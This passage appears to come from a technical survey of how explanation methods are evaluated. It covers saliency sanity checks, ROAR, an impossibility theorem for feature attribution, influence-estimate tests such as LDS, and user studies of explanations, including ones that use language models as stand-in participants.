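Passing the checks is weak evidence of faithfulness. A method that drew random scores for every image would pass, because its maps would always change. The gradient passed too, but did worse than random in ROAR.

Failing the test may also be weaker evidence than it seems. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains nothing but a digit, so a trained network's correct map highlights the digit and an untrained network's map may too. The two maps can then look alike even if the method depends on the network.

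Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which the correct map should look different. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and it highlighted the espresso but not the baboon. These results are mainly example images. They show that guided backpropagation can depend on the network, but not that it is as faithful as the gradient. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the checks may be too weak to choose between methods.

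### Planting the answer

The espresso task can also be used to test an attribution against a known answer. If the label depends on only one of the two photographs, a network can't be accurate unless it uses that one, so an attribution that highlights the other photograph is probably wrong. However, Yona and Greenfeld's network was only about 77% accurate, so it could have used the wrong photograph in some cases.

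Hooker and colleagues planted an answer in numerical data to check ROAR itself. They generated states with 16 features from

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}.$$

Here $z$ and $\eta$ are random numbers drawn for each state, $\epsilon$ is separate noise for each feature, and $a$ and $d$ are fixed lists. The label is whether $z$ is positive. Only the first four entries of $a$ are nonzero, so only four features contain information about the label. The next test used the worst possible ranking, which removes the other 12 features first. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, as it would under a good ranking. With ROAR's retraining, accuracy stayed the same until 75% of the features had been removed and only informative ones were left to remove.

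The formula suggests a different reading from that of Hooker and colleagues, who take this as proof that retraining is necessary. All 16 features contain the noise $\eta$. A least-squares model, the kind they used, gives the 12 "uninformative" features some weight because they help it to estimate $\eta$ and subtract it from the other four. The original model therefore relies on them, and its accuracy falls without them because it can no longer use them to remove the noise. A retrained model can instead cancel $\eta$ by comparing the four informative features with one another. ROAR correctly identified which features contained the label, but this doesn't answer the question of which features the original model used.

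Building the model by hand avoids this problem, since its designer knows exactly which features it uses. But knowing the model completely still doesn't determine how to divide credit among the features. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$, for example, credits of (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1) are all defensible.

### An impossibility theorem

A positive score does not always mean that raising the feature would raise the output, though people often read it that way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for many methods, using the score to predict this can be no better than guessing. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Complete, as before, means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of single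 features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

A model with one feature shows the problem. Let the state be $x = 1$ and the baseline 0, and compare

$$f(x) = x \qquad \text{and} \qquad g(x) = \min(4x,\ 3 - 2x).$$

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the state, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But at $x = 1$, increasing the feature raises the output of $f$ and lowers the output of $g$. An applicant whose income has a score of 1 can't tell from that score whether earning more would help.

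The theorem assumes that the feature can vary over a range around its current value, and that the baseline gives some weight to values beyond the neighbourhood being studied. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the state with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks satisfy this if they are large enough. For any local behaviour and any score, some model then has both, because its designer can adjust the function far from the state until the score has the required value.

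Suppose someone uses the score to decide between two local behaviours, such as rising and falling. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the lowest probability of a correct answer among all rising models and the lowest among all falling models add up to at most 1, a total that a coin toss also achieves. This holds for every state, not only for states near a decision boundary.

This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce the models it relies on. So Bilodeau and colleagues also studied an average case, with models of the form $ax^n - x$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. For the state $x = 1$ and a suitable baseline, the score has the wrong sign for between 25% and 50% of the models.

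They then tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each dataset. They changed one feature by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether raising it gave a higher average output than lowering it. They also recorded whether the output varied unusually strongly. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, though not reliably.

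The theorem doesn't rule out several uses of attributions. If the model is linear, all the usual methods recover its behaviour exactly. In any model that has a gradient, the gradient correctly describes the effect of sufficiently small changes to the input. Someone who only wants to divide the difference between a prediction and its baseline among the features can still use complete scores, which do this by definition. The theorem also doesn't apply to yes-or-no features, because they have no range of nearby values.

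Another way around the problem is to test the model directly. To find the true effect of one feature, Bilodeau and colleagues ran the network on 20 altered copies of the state. Doing this for each of 784 pixels would take 15,680 evaluations, fewer than the 50,000 samples Lundberg and Lee used for one digit. But the number of evaluations needed to test pixels together grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For a watermark of 10 pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting an effect with over 90% probability would take about 20,000 evaluations, given a limit on how steeply the output can change.

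Other impossibility results concern correlated features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves one that applies even to very simple functions, and proposes scoring features in groups instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, considers equally good models that rank correlated features differently. No complete ranking can be faithful to each model and also stay the same after retraining. Averaging over many models makes the ranking stable, but features with interchangeable roles then tie.

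### Removing one example and retraining

*Leave-one-out retraining* tests an example-based explanation directly by removing an example from the training data, retraining the model, and comparing its prediction with the original. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that this requires one retraining per example, which is infeasible for large language models. Even CIFAR-10 would require 50,000 retrainings.

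In a large network, even one such check can be uninformative, because retraining also changes predictions by chance, as in the neighbour-removal experiment. Suppose the loss on a test image varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and removing one example raises the average loss by 0.001. With $m$ runs on each side of the comparison, the standard error is $0.05\sqrt{2/m}$. Reducing it to 0.0005, half the size of the effect, takes 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it. One example's effect usually shrinks as the training set grows, but the randomness of training remains.

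Leave-one-out retraining also misses information that several examples share, as with the 50 photographs of one church. *Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025) shows that this can happen even when the examples aren't near-copies. In its example, a curve passes exactly through a training point, and removing that point doesn't change the curve because the other points determine it.

### Predicting the effect of many removals

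The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) tests influence estimates on larger changes to the training data. Researchers draw many random subsets of the data and train a model on each. For each subset, they add up the influence scores of its examples to predict the retrained model's output, then compare the prediction with the model's actual output. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs across subsets. A score of 1 means both are in the same order, and 0 means no relation between their rankings.

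For example, suppose the scores of A, B and C are 5, −1 and 2. The predictions for the subsets {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C} are then 4, 7 and 1. If the actual outputs are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, the predictions put the top two subsets in the wrong order, and the LDS is 0.5.

Removing many examples at once produces larger effects than removing one, and every training run provides evidence about all the examples. But the LDS measures how well sums of the estimates track the model's outputs across random subsets, so a method could score well and still be wrong about the three examples a user sees. The randomness of training also keeps the LDS below 1 even for perfect estimates, unless researchers average several networks per subset.

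Yang and colleagues used the LDS to compare influence methods when labels contain errors. Their own method, Integrated Influence, applies the idea of Integrated Gradients to training labels. It starts from labels chosen to make the model predict the test example poorly, moves them gradually to their real values, and adds up each training example's influence along the way.

The first experiment used linear regression on 100 training examples with 10 features, with random errors added to the target values. Models were trained on 5,000 random subsets, and the experiment was repeated 100 times. The second experiment used small networks trained on 5,000 MNIST images. A separate test checked whether each method could find the wrong labels after 10% were flipped in sets of 1,000 images. A method's score was the chance that it ranked a mislabelled image above a correctly labelled one.

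| Test | Influence functions | TracIn | TRAK | Integrated Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, LDS: training noise 0.1, test noise 1 | 0.856 | 0.815 | Not tested | 0.859 |
| Regression, LDS: training noise 1, test noise 1 | 0.634 | 0.607 | Not tested | 0.744 |
| Regression, LDS: training noise 1, test noise 0.1 | 0.423 | 0.405 | Not tested | 0.768 |
| MNIST, LDS | 0.104 | 0.138 | 0.112 | 0.164 |
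| MNIST, finding wrong labels | 0.869 | 0.853 | 0.866 | 0.885 |
| CIFAR-10, finding wrong labels | Out of memory | 0.677 | 0.728 | 0.736 |

With little noise in the training data, influence functions did as well as the new method. With more noise they did much worse, even though linear regression meets their assumptions. Training on different subsets of noisy data can produce quite different models, and influence functions estimate only small changes from the original model.

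Integrated Influence came first in every row, but its inventors ran the comparison, and they used small datasets. The order of the other methods depended on the test. On MNIST, TracIn was second best at predicting retrained networks and worst at finding wrong labels, while influence functions ranked the other way round. All the LDS values on MNIST are low, so none of the methods predicted the retrained networks well. Random training probably explains part of the gap from the regression results, since Yang and colleagues trained only one network per subset and linear regression has no such randomness.

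How well a method performs also depends on which output it tries to explain. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) trained networks on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with between 5% and 40% of the labels wrong. Most earlier work estimates each example's effect on the loss, but the loss was often not the best output to use for finding the wrong labels. An estimator that looks poor may therefore do well on a different output.

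### Do the tests agree?

Different tests of feature attributions often give conflicting results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a study by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular measures of faithfulness were only weakly correlated, and the best method on one measure was often the worst on another.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines criteria that rank the same pair of explanations differently. Two of them are *comprehensiveness*, how far the output falls when the highlighted features are removed, and *sufficiency*, how far it falls when only those features remain. A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and a small fall in the sufficiency test. The two can conflict even in a simple model such as

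$$f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2) + 0.6\,x_3.$$

At (1, 1, 1) the output is 1.6. Suppose one explanation highlights feature 1, another highlights feature 3, and removed features become 0.

| Highlighted feature | Fall when removed | Fall when only it remains |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Feature 3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Comprehensiveness favours feature 3, because feature 2 can replace feature 1. Sufficiency favours feature 1, because it produces most of the output by itself. Deletion tests resemble comprehensiveness and insertion tests resemble sufficiency, so there is no reason to expect their rankings to match in a network with many redundant features. Deletion tests are better for finding out what would happen if a sensor failed, and insertion tests are better for finding a small part of the input that is enough for the prediction.

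There is less evidence on whether rankings hold as the number of features grows. Bilodeau and colleagues provide the clearest contrast. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could beat guessing on their tabular datasets, which mostly had around 10 features, but every method was close to guessing on images. They suggest that the networks trained on tables were simpler, which would make the gradient a better guide. But the image tests also used a different kind of network, and SHAP had to hide blocks of pixels because single pixels have too many subsets to sample. Bley and colleagues' results for k-NN have the same limitation, since SHAP beat LRP-KNN on a dataset with 6 features but lost on images with 784, where it had too few samples. To separate these causes, an experiment would have to add features to one task while keeping the model and the sampling effort per feature the same. Hooker and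 colleagues' formula could generate such data with 16 or 16,000 features.

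## Testing explanations on people

An explanation can match the model perfectly and still not help anyone. To test whether explanations help, researchers give people a task, show explanations to only some of them and compare the results. These results depend heavily on the task and on how often the model is wrong.

### What user studies measure

Some studies ask participants to predict the model's output from an explanation. Others show the output and ask whether it is right, which measures how well people catch errors. When participants make the final decision, researchers can measure *joint accuracy*, how often the person and the model together reach the right answer. They can also compare *reliance*, how often people follow the model, when the model is right and when it is wrong.

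A study can mislead if it reports only how often participants accept a model's right answers, or only how often they reject its wrong ones. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, participants accept 70 of the 80 right answers and reject 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so they judge 80 cases correctly. With explanations, they trust the model more and accept 78 of the right answers, but reject only 5 of the wrong ones. They judge 83 cases correctly but catch half as many errors.

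The example also shows why a study needs a control group that sees the same inputs and outputs without an explanation. A researcher who measured only the 83 might credit all of it to the explanation, although people reach 80 without one. A stricter control is a *placebo explanation*, which looks like a real explanation but contains no information about the model. It separates the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of seeing any explanation.

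### Neighbours and heatmaps for photographs

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to judge whether an image network had labelled photographs correctly. About half of them saw ImageNet photographs of all kinds, and the others saw dogs of 120 breeds. Everyone saw the network's label and its confidence in that label. One group saw nothing more, while each of the other groups also saw one of four aids:

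- a GradCAM heatmap
- a heatmap from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small regions that most strongly support the label
- a heatmap from a separate program that finds the most noticeable object without consulting the network
- the three training photographs with the predicted label whose embeddings were nearest to the input's.

The table gives each group's average accuracy.

| Shown with the label | ImageNet | Dogs |
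|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| GradCAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Object finder | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three neighbours | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, people shown neighbours did 3.6 points better than people shown confidence alone. This difference is about twice the standard error implied by the spread of individual scores, which is moderate evidence that neighbours helped. Nguyen and colleagues report significant differences on ImageNet only between neighbours and two of the heatmaps, GradCAM and the object finder. People did hardly better with GradCAM than with the object finder, which suggests that GradCAM's connection to the network gave them little useful information. On dogs, both neighbours and extremal perturbation made people significantly less accurate than confidence alone.

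Before each question, all participants, including the control group, saw three random training photographs with the predicted label. The gain on ImageNet therefore measures how much the nearest examples help beyond random ones. The study did not test plain gradients, Integrated Gradients or SHAP, because Nguyen and colleagues had found in a pilot study that the maps from these methods were too noisy to be useful.

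The network's label was wrong for two-thirds of the images. Half of these were photographs that the network had simply misclassified, and the other half were photographs that Nguyen and colleagues had altered slightly to fool it. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, which is higher than any group's average on the dog images.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine-learning researchers on ImageNet. The six who saw neighbours averaged 76.67%, and the five who saw GradCAM averaged 68.00%. With groups this small, one or two unusual people could account for much of the gap. No researcher worked without an explanation, so the result doesn't show whether either kind of explanation helped.

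### Why neighbours helped with objects but not with dogs

Splitting the results by whether the label was right shows what changed. These figures exclude the altered photographs.

| Shown with the label | ImageNet, right | ImageNet, wrong | Dogs, right | Dogs, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 85.62% | 60.80% | 75.14% | 41.71% |
| Three neighbours | 89.28% | 63.33% | 79.56% | 33.01% |

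Showing people the nearest neighbours helped them accept right labels and reject wrong ones on ImageNet, but on images of dogs it made them more likely to accept a label whether it was right or wrong.

The likely reason is that all the neighbours came from the predicted class. If the network labels a bee-eater as a lorikeet, the participant sees three lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacks. But if it labels a Gordon setter as a mountain dog, the participant sees three mountain dogs that look much like the setter to someone who doesn't know the breeds. Choosing the nearest examples makes this mistake harder to notice, because it selects the photographs of the wrong breed that are most like the input. A plain k-NN list could have warned the participant by including a dog of another breed.

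Whether the extra trust does harm depends on how often the network is right. On dogs, seeing neighbours raised people's accuracy by 4.4 points when the network's label was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, neighbours would improve overall accuracy whenever the network was right more than about 66% of the time, and it labels about 77% of dog photographs correctly. When Nguyen and colleagues reweighted their results to match the natural mix of photographs, people with neighbours did best, at 82.88%. A rule that accepted any label with a confidence of at least 0.5 scored 81.14%. The fall in people's accuracy on wrong labels, from 41.71% to 33.01%, is still a concern if explanations are meant to help people catch rare errors.

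Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether three automatic scores could have predicted which heatmaps would help. These localisation scores compare a heatmap with a box that a person has drawn around the object. Their correlations with participants' accuracy were between 0.15 and 0.22 for GradCAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 in the other cases. Only about two people judged each image with a given heatmap, so the accuracy for a single image was very noisy, which would weaken any correlation. The scores measure localisation rather than faithfulness, so this result doesn't apply to deletion tests.

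### Placebo explanations

A year earlier, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, had tested the belief that any explanation is better than none. They showed 796 people bar charts of feature scores for two models that predicted the prices of New York Airbnb listings, and asked which model would be more accurate. One model had learned from New York listings and the other from Los Angeles listings, so the New York model was more accurate. The scores came from a linear model (ridge or lasso regression) or from SHAP, except in the placebo group, which saw random numbers.

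| Scores shown | 19 numeric features | With eight more features, mostly categories |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

SHAP reached 69.5% and the placebo, random scores, reached 60.2% on the same data, so SHAP's content accounted for only about 9 of the 19.5 points of improvement over guessing. Dinu and colleagues suggest that participants, against the instructions, chose the model with the lower error on the example shown. That would have given the right answer for six of the ten examples. On the same data, people who saw the ridge model's true weights did worse than people who saw random scores.

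The charts contained between 1 and 19 features, and Dinu and colleagues found no evidence that the number of features affected people's choices. An earlier study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people could predict a model's output better when it used fewer features. These results could both be true, because predicting a price means combining all the features, whereas people might need only one odd score to notice that a model was trained on data from the wrong city. Nineteen bars are still easy to read, so the result from Dinu and colleagues is only weak evidence about inputs with hundreds of features.

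### Typical examples instead of near ones

Typical examples of the wrong class might reveal an error that near examples of that class can hide. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested this with handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script, so that participants would have no expertise in the task. Their method combines feature attribution with examples.

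1. Use LIME on 1,000 training images of each digit to find the patches that matter most to the network.
2. Keep the patches that matter across the whole class, and reduce them to no more than seven distinct ones.
3. Make a typical image $P$ of the digit by taking the median of each pixel over its training images.
4. Show the three training images of the predicted digit that differ least from $P$ within those patches.

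The difference for a training image $N$ is

$$\sum_i \|M_i \odot (N - P)\|^2,$$

where $M_i$ is 1 inside patch $i$ and 0 elsewhere. The input itself doesn't appear in this formula. If the method ranks all the training images of the predicted digit, as Ford and Keane describe, every input with the same predicted digit gets the same three images. They are examples of the class more than neighbours of the input.

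Ninety-eight people judged 36 predictions, half of which were wrong. One group saw the typical images, and the other saw ordinary neighbours from the predicted class. The group that saw the typical images judged 70% of the predictions correctly, compared with 65% for the other group, and took less time per prediction (12.9 seconds compared with 15.7).

People rated how correct each prediction seemed on a five-point scale. The group with typical images rated wrong predictions 2.49 on average, compared with 2.83 in the other group. Both groups rated correct predictions about 4.3, so the typical images helped people notice wrong predictions without making them doubt the correct ones. The images did not make people trust the system more or find the explanations more helpful.

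The study had no group without an explanation. Near examples from the predicted class may have made people worse at this task, as they did with dogs. In that case, people shown typical images might have done no better than they would have with no explanation. Typical images also reveal less about the model, because they don't show which training examples the network treats as similar to the input.

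### Explaining a distance by analogy

When a network supplies the distance, a list of neighbours doesn't explain why they count as near. Natesan Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2022), in *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners*, explain models that take two inputs and output the distance between them. One of their methods approximates the distance by

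$$(x - y)^\top A\, (x - y).$$

It fits the table $A$ to altered copies of the two inputs, much as LIME fits a weighted sum. The diagonal entries of $A$ score differences in single features, and the other entries score combinations. When two sentences differ only in whether a man plays a harp or a keyboard, "harp" and "keyboard" each add to the distance. The entry for their combination is negative and cancels part of that increase, presumably because both are instruments.

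Their other method explains the distance between two inputs by showing analogies, which are other pairs related in a similar way. It looks for pairs that the model places about as far apart as the original two, preferring those whose embeddings differ in a similar direction, and tries to select pairs that differ from one another. In one example, two sentences describe the same logging and fishing operations, but one also mentions a dolphin scheme. The analogy is two sentences about Singapore's trade, one of which adds that Singapore is a small city-state. The model's distances for the two pairs are 0.19 and 0.21, which suggests it gives little weight to the extra detail.

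In one study, 41 participants, most with backgrounds in data science, engineering or business analytics, used explanations to predict whether the model would rate two sentences as similar, somewhat similar or dissimilar. They did significantly better with either of these methods than with three alternatives, and there was no significant difference between the two.

However, both kinds of explanation nearly revealed the answer. The feature scores came with the approximation's own estimate of the distance. The analogies came with the model's distances, and the method had chosen analogies with nearly the same distance as the pair in question, so a participant could copy that distance without understanding the analogy. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues offer evidence that people did use their judgement, but no group saw the distances alone. In all their experiments, they switched off the option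 to use the feature scores to choose the analogies, so the study doesn't show whether combining the two would help people more.

### When explanations change people's minds

To measure reliance directly, researchers can ask people to decide before they see the model's suggestion and then let them change their answer. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, did this with 283 people, who predicted whether university students would finish their degrees or drop out. The AI's suggestions were right for 11 of the 15 students. Some participants saw no explanation, and the others saw which features mattered, shown as a bar chart, a written text or highlighting in the data table.

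Participants were right 65.5% of the time on their own and 72.3% after seeing the AI's suggestions, but they would have scored 73.3% by accepting every suggestion. They could tell good suggestions from bad ones to some extent. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, they switched to it 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong.

The longer explanations were more persuasive. Compared with no explanation, text multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 and bar charts by 4.9. Multiplying the odds by 6.5 raises a 33% chance of switching to 76%, so the chance itself a little more than doubles. The estimates are very uncertain, with a 95% interval for text that runs from 2 to 22.

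Persuasive explanations did not necessarily help people tell whether the AI was right. Among people with no experience of AI, those who saw text switched in 76.7% of cases when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. People with AI experience who saw text distinguished these cases better, switching in 51.1% of cases when the AI was right and 36.9% when it was wrong.

Many participants hardly read the explanations. In 44.8% of cases they spent less than five seconds on them. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation to test attention, and 87% of the people who saw it failed to follow it. All of them had already chosen the answer that the AI then suggested, so they had little reason to read on. Across the study, participants took about half as long to make their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't.

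The comparison between formats has a serious weakness, because some of the difference in persuasion may come from a change of system. The groups with highlighting or no explanation took part in a first round, in which Spillner and colleagues fixed the suggestions in advance and made explanations to fit them. The groups with text or bar charts took part in a second round, which used a real model and SHAP scores.

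### Language models as stand-in participants

User studies take time and are hard to repeat. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tried replacing the participants with multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text. They adapted five published studies and asked 14 models to respond as a participant would, then compared how the models and the people ranked different kinds of explanation.

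They argue that the ranking can be right even if the scores are wrong. Suppose people score 76% when shown neighbours and 72% without an explanation, while a language model scores 90% and 88%. The model's scores are 14 and 16 points too high, but the order stays the same because these errors differ by only 2 points, less than the true gap of 4. The order is therefore hardest to reproduce when the gap between explanations is small.

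The table gives the rank correlation between the language models and people, averaged over the 14 models.

| Task in the original study | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether to see a recommended film | 0.76 |
| Learning to predict outcomes from explained examples | 0.71 |
| Making decisions with AI advice | 0.67 |
| Improving a model by editing its training data | 0.57 |
| Rating advice to rejected loan applicants | 0.51 |

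Averaged over the five studies, individual models ranged from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini.

Two of the original studies concern counterfactuals, which the experiments above did not test. In a study by Warren and colleagues, people who learned about blood alcohol levels from counterfactuals later answered 63.6% of new cases correctly, compared with 59.0% for people who saw no explanation. Tominaga and colleagues found that, after a loan refusal, people were moderately less willing to follow advice that asked for larger changes, which gives some support to searching for the smallest change.

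Chen and colleagues' study of AI advice compared attributions with neighbours. People predicted incomes most accurately with neighbours, less accurately with no AI advice, and least accurately with attributions. The rankings from all 14 language models correlated positively with this one. But three conditions can be ranked in only six orders, and half of those have a correlation of at least 0.5 with the human ranking, so a model that ranked the conditions at random would often seem to agree with people. The control group received neither explanations nor AI advice, so comparing the other groups with it doesn't separate the effects of the two.

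Chen and colleagues had also asked people to guess professions from short biographies. The language models were already so accurate at this task that explanations could hardly improve their answers, and Kenny and colleagues left it out of their main results. On the task of improving a model, the two newest Claude models tested had correlations of −0.5. The original study had found small differences between explanations on that task, and by the argument about errors, problems are expected when differences are small.

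Kenny and colleagues recommend using language models alongside user studies, for example to choose which explanations to test on people. This assumes that explanations that work for a language model also tend to work for people. The assumption is weakest for long explanations, because a language model processes all the text it receives, while Spillner and colleagues' participants often spent less than five seconds looking. A language model could work through five neighbours with 784 laboratory measurements each, so it might rate such an explanation highly even though no doctor would finish reading it.
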